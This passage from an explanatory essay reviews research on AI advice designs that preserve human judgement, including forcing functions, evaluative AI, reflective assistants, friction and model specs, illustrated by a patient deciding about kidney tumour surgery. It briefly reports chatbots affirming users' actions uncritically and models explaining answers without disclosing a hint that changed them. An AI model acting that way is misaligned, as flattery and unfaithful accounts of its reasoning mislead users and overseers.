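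Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64). They liked the forcing designs slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), although that difference could be due to chance. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

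The benefit also depended on the user's need for cognition, which is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct decision meant choosing both the best ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these decisions from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, which was not a significant change. The two groups gained almost equally on the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy between such groups when 288 people judged loan applications, but participants saw the AI's advice immediately and the study did not test forcing.

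Later work gives further reasons for caution. Cau and Spano cite warnings from several studies that when people answer first and then revise, any improvement may come from agreeing with the AI more, including when it is wrong. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made people defer to the machine more, and notes that doctors can develop "alert fatigue". The right moment for advice may also depend on how much time people have. In an experiment cited in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), early access to a language model helped people think critically under time pressure but could hinder them when they had enough time.

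Writing down her own answer first gives the woman with the tumour a record of what she cared about before she saw the recommendation, a benefit that these experiments did not measure. If she writes that she is leaning towards monitoring because of her husband, and changes her mind after seeing the recommendation, she can look back and ask whether she learned something or merely adopted the tool's priorities.

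### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller thinks that most explainable AI follows a "recommend and defend" pattern, in which the system gives an answer and then justifies it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the person proposes or selects hypotheses, and the system provides evidence for and against each one without recommending any. A surgeon who suspects that a tumour will grow could ask for the evidence for and against this, then do the same for the possibility that it will not.

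*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that calculates how strongly each piece of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. People using it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to reject help they should have accepted.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no such gain in accuracy but did find a difference in how much evidence people required before saying yes. Suppose two surgeons each assess 200 tumours, of which 100 will grow. The first predicts growth for 80 of the growing tumours and 20 of the others. The second predicts growth for 85 of the growing tumours and 25 of the others. Both are right about 160 tumours, but the second surgeon needs less evidence to predict growth, so she misses fewer growing tumours and worries more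 patients needlessly.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures this threshold with the formula

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of growing tumours that the surgeon identifies, and F is the share of the other tumours for which she wrongly predicts growth. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where a share of one half falls at zero. The first surgeon's threshold is 0 and the second's is about −0.18. A lower threshold means that the surgeon needs less evidence to predict growth.

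Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. The AI's output was right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how much lower thresholds were among people who worked with AI than among those who worked without it.

| Help from the AI | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
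| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence, and explanations were associated with the largest shift. Tools for exploring alternatives did not prevent the shift when people also saw a recommendation. Despite these shifts, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

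The recommendations lowered people's threshold, a shift Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias". People without AI were very cautious, with an average threshold of about 1.16, so the shift moved them closer to neutral. This may or may not be an improvement, depending on which mistake is worse. A surgeon may have good reason to want more evidence before operating than before ordering another scan, and she should decide how much more. If a recommendation changes her standard without her realizing it, she is no longer fully making that decision herself.

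Benk and Miller also suggest that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people's knowledge of the task did not affect their thresholds. But their participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so we can infer little about surgeons from this result.

Evaluative AI takes time and effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) therefore recommends it for fields such as medicine and law, where the stakes are high and experts have time to explore their options. Miller concedes that recommendations may work best when people have to make a large number of decisions. A loan officer with 72 seconds for each application could not examine the evidence for and against every one.

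### Starting from the person's own reasons

A tool that lists evidence depends on what its developers thought to include. The woman's husband, for example, appears in no hospital record of her tumour. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a design that can take such facts into account because the user supplies them. With their assistant, ExtendAI, people first write down what they plan to do and why. A language model then inserts comments into their text, pointing out gaps and further considerations. The researchers instructed the model not to recommend specific options, though in early tests it occasionally did.

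The researchers compared ExtendAI with RecommendAI, which suggests specific investments when the user presses a button. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, managed a pretend portfolio on behalf of a cautious 40-year-old. They chose from 31 funds and used each assistant once, in random order.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
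| Funds examined, on average | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Would use such an assistant in real life | 86% | 76% |

People using RecommendAI took 45 per cent of their trades directly from its suggestions, and one participant admitted following it "without thinking too much about it". With ExtendAI, 23 per cent of trades differed from what people had planned before they read its comments. Both assistants helped people spread their portfolios better across countries and industries, with ExtendAI doing slightly better on countries and RecommendAI on industries.

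Reicherts and colleagues think that the gap between confidence and later satisfaction with RecommendAI may be a form of overreliance. That is possible, but the study was small, and the researchers reported no significance tests and invented the price movements that determined the results. A person can also be dissatisfied with a good decision that turned out badly.

Some people who used ExtendAI found it hard to put their strategy into words. Others got little from its comments because they had already made up their minds, and one noticed that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. An assistant that builds on a person's reasoning can easily reinforce it. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that advice must come after people have had thoughts of their own but while they can still change them.

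In the kidney case, the woman might write, "I prefer monitoring because nobody else can look after my husband." A useful comment would point out that she has not said whether a relative or a care service could help for a few weeks. A list of survival figures would not have prompted her to consider this. Her main reason against surgery would be weaker if someone could help and better founded if nobody could.

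### Putting the evidence next to the answer

People can also check an AI's claims more easily if they can see the evidence behind them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI that labelled claims as true or false. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Everyone could open two documents the AI had used. They then either accepted the verdict or said they would do more research.

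People accepted 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Neither the type of explanation nor its absence made a significant difference. Participants said they used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Explanations mostly affected how much people read. Of those who received no explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that received one.

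Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved people's judgement. But it does show that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this experiment the documents opened on the same screen, and only three of the 208 participants never looked at any.

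But people can read evidence and still judge it badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents that contained statistics. A page of numbers about kidney tumours from a chatbot might impress the woman even if the patients in the study were nothing like her. She would need to know who the patients were, and she might need her surgeon's help to compare them with herself.

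### Taking options away

Some systems help people by narrowing their choices. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. Everyone saw six actions, but for some people the AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, the right action was always among those still available.

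People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than people with more. This was inevitable because the one button they could press was always correct. If the AI had greyed out the right action by mistake, they could not have saved the drone.

Participants with one action also felt less autonomous than those with two, four or six, and they found the work less meaningful than those with two or six. The difference in autonomy grew with experience. People with two actions rated their autonomy about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one after the first round, and about 1 point higher after the fifth. Neither rating differed clearly among people with two, four and six actions, so having some choice seems to have mattered more than having many options.

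Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to care about motivation when designing such systems. But participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so doing well may have made them feel more autonomous.

The feeling was accurate here, because people with only one available action had no choice. A hospital tool that greyed out "monitoring" would likewise take the woman's decision from her, however good its predictions were. Narrowing is easier to defend when there are too many options to examine. Someone choosing a pension could reasonably ask an AI to reduce 400 funds to five, provided she knows how it selected them and can still see the rest.

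### Written principles for chat assistants

A hospital can decide in advance whether its tool shows a recommendation or a list of evidence. A general-purpose chatbot can do either, depending on its training and how the user phrases the question. Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised Spec is based on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care.

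*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes facilitating human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains how this can conflict with serving a user's deeper interests. A model that only follows instructions literally may fail people when they have overlooked something, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own.

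OpenAI says the model may help the user reflect but must not decide for them. For example, it can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. It should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Suppose a chatbot infers from earlier conversations that the woman with the tumour will choose monitoring. On this principle, it could remind her of what she has said about her husband, but it should not write to the surgeon as if she had chosen.

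The same idea can also be applied to dependence. On reflection, most people would be happy to let an AI add up their expenses for the rest of their lives. But some people sent romantic messages written by Claude and later felt that the words were not theirs, so they evidently were not happy with that kind of reliance. A chatbot could ask someone who wants a tenth such message whether they would like help finding their own words.

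In Newsroom America's summary, honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A chatbot that followed this principle would tell the woman if it had no good data on patients with blood results like hers. Being truthful about its reasons is harder for a model. Models often explain an answer without mentioning a hint that changed it, and a developer cannot fix this just by asking for honesty.

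Anthropic has a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule, such as telling users about overlooked consequences. A model with good character might do better in situations that no rule covers, such as noticing that a frightened patient needs time more than information. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't show how the model should handle difficult cases. "Should I have surgery?" is a difficult case, because the woman may be asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one.

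Models may not behave as developers' written principles intend. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests of how AI affects the people who use it, found that models scored relatively low on user agency and cognition. They were weak at giving information in a way that preserves people's autonomy, and no model passed on "planning-related cognitive intrusion". The researchers warn that this last result may partly reflect a fault in their scoring. They also did not test the special modes that some products offer for learners or children.

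The experiment on charitable donations also gives some reason for doubt, because in most conversations ChatGPT affirmed what people were doing. Affirmation does little to help someone who has overlooked something, even though it can feel like respect for their choice.

### Friction and paternalism

Forcing functions, reflective questions and withheld recommendations deliberately add friction, making a system slower or harder to use. A critic can object that this is paternalistic, because an adult who asks a direct question presumably wants an answer, and a company that makes her think first is interfering with her for her own good.

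The seriousness of this objection depends on the kind of friction. A question she can skip hardly limits her freedom, but requiring her to complete an exercise before she sees the answer limits it more, especially if she is ill and tired and has already thought about her decision for weeks. Friction can also involve deception. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who had to wait 30 seconds saw a message that the AI was processing the image, although the delay was only meant to make them think. A company that did this would be deceiving its customers to protect their judgement.

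*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) proposes that friction should be "legible", so that people understand why they are being asked to pause and how to continue. A chatbot could say, "I can give you a recommendation now, but it may help to tell me first what matters most to you." Good surgeons do something similar, and few patients would call it paternalistic.

*Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of six designers, recommends that people should also be able to opt out of friction. But it reports that one designer copied the AI's output word for word without friction, then rejected the version with friction outright. The people who most need to slow down may be the least willing to do so, so optional friction will miss some of them. A hospital that respects its patients' autonomy has to accept this, just as it accepts that some patients will not read the leaflet.

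Another objection is that users prefer direct answers, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Reicherts and colleagues' study, 11 people preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people judging urgent medical cases preferred having both information and recommendations to having no AI. Several said that a recommendation had prompted them to reflect when it disagreed with their first decision, so direct advice does not always stop people from thinking. Preferences are also a poor measure of how well a design supports judgement, because people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment tended to like the systems that misled them. Preferences still matter, because people can switch to another chatbot if they find one tiresome.

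The most serious objection is that withholding a good recommendation can harm people. The surgeon's tool is right about 80 patients in 100, while she is right about roughly 65. If the hospital hid the tool's predictions to make her think for herself, up to 15 more patients in every 100 could receive a wrong prediction. Showing her evidence for and against each hypothesis might make up some of the difference, but we can't assume it would make up all of it. If surgery would save 95 patients in 100 and monitoring only 60, it would be cruel to answer the woman's question with a question about her values.

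This objection applies mainly to facts. *It Matters How You Say It* suggests direct answers for objective factual claims and slower, more reflective styles for subjective or high-stakes topics. The woman's decision involves both, so an AI could tell her plainly how likely the tumour is to grow and how many patients survive with each option, then ask what matters most to her. It could recommend surgery if she wants the best chance of surviving ten years, or monitoring if she most wants to avoid a long recovery this year. She would get the advice she asked for and could see which value judgement it rests on.

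### Letting people choose the kind of help

Users could choose a design for themselves if no design suits everyone. Many participants in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) wanted to switch between reflective questions and direct help. One participant found Socratic questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing. The study found no kind of friction that was always productive, because the same constraint could help or obstruct people depending on when it appeared and what they were trying to do.

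Users exercise autonomy when they choose a mode. The woman might ask for plain figures about her tumour, questions about her priorities and no recommendation until she has talked to her husband. Or, if she is exhausted, she might ask for the tool's answer with one sentence of reasons. People can also choose a mode to guard against their own habits. An investor who knows that he follows tips too readily could set his assistant to ask for his reasons before it suggests a trade.

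A system that offers a choice of modes still needs a default, and many people will never change it. Defaults influenced even people who had been told about them, so a company that makes direct answers the default is steering its users as much as one that starts with questions. Companies also have a commercial reason to choose the mode people find most pleasant. A hospital could reasonably take a different approach for a decision like the woman's, which she makes once and may be unable to undo. It could start with a question about her priorities, explain why it is asking, and put the recommendation one click away. The same default would be a nuisance for a driver who wants the fastest route home.
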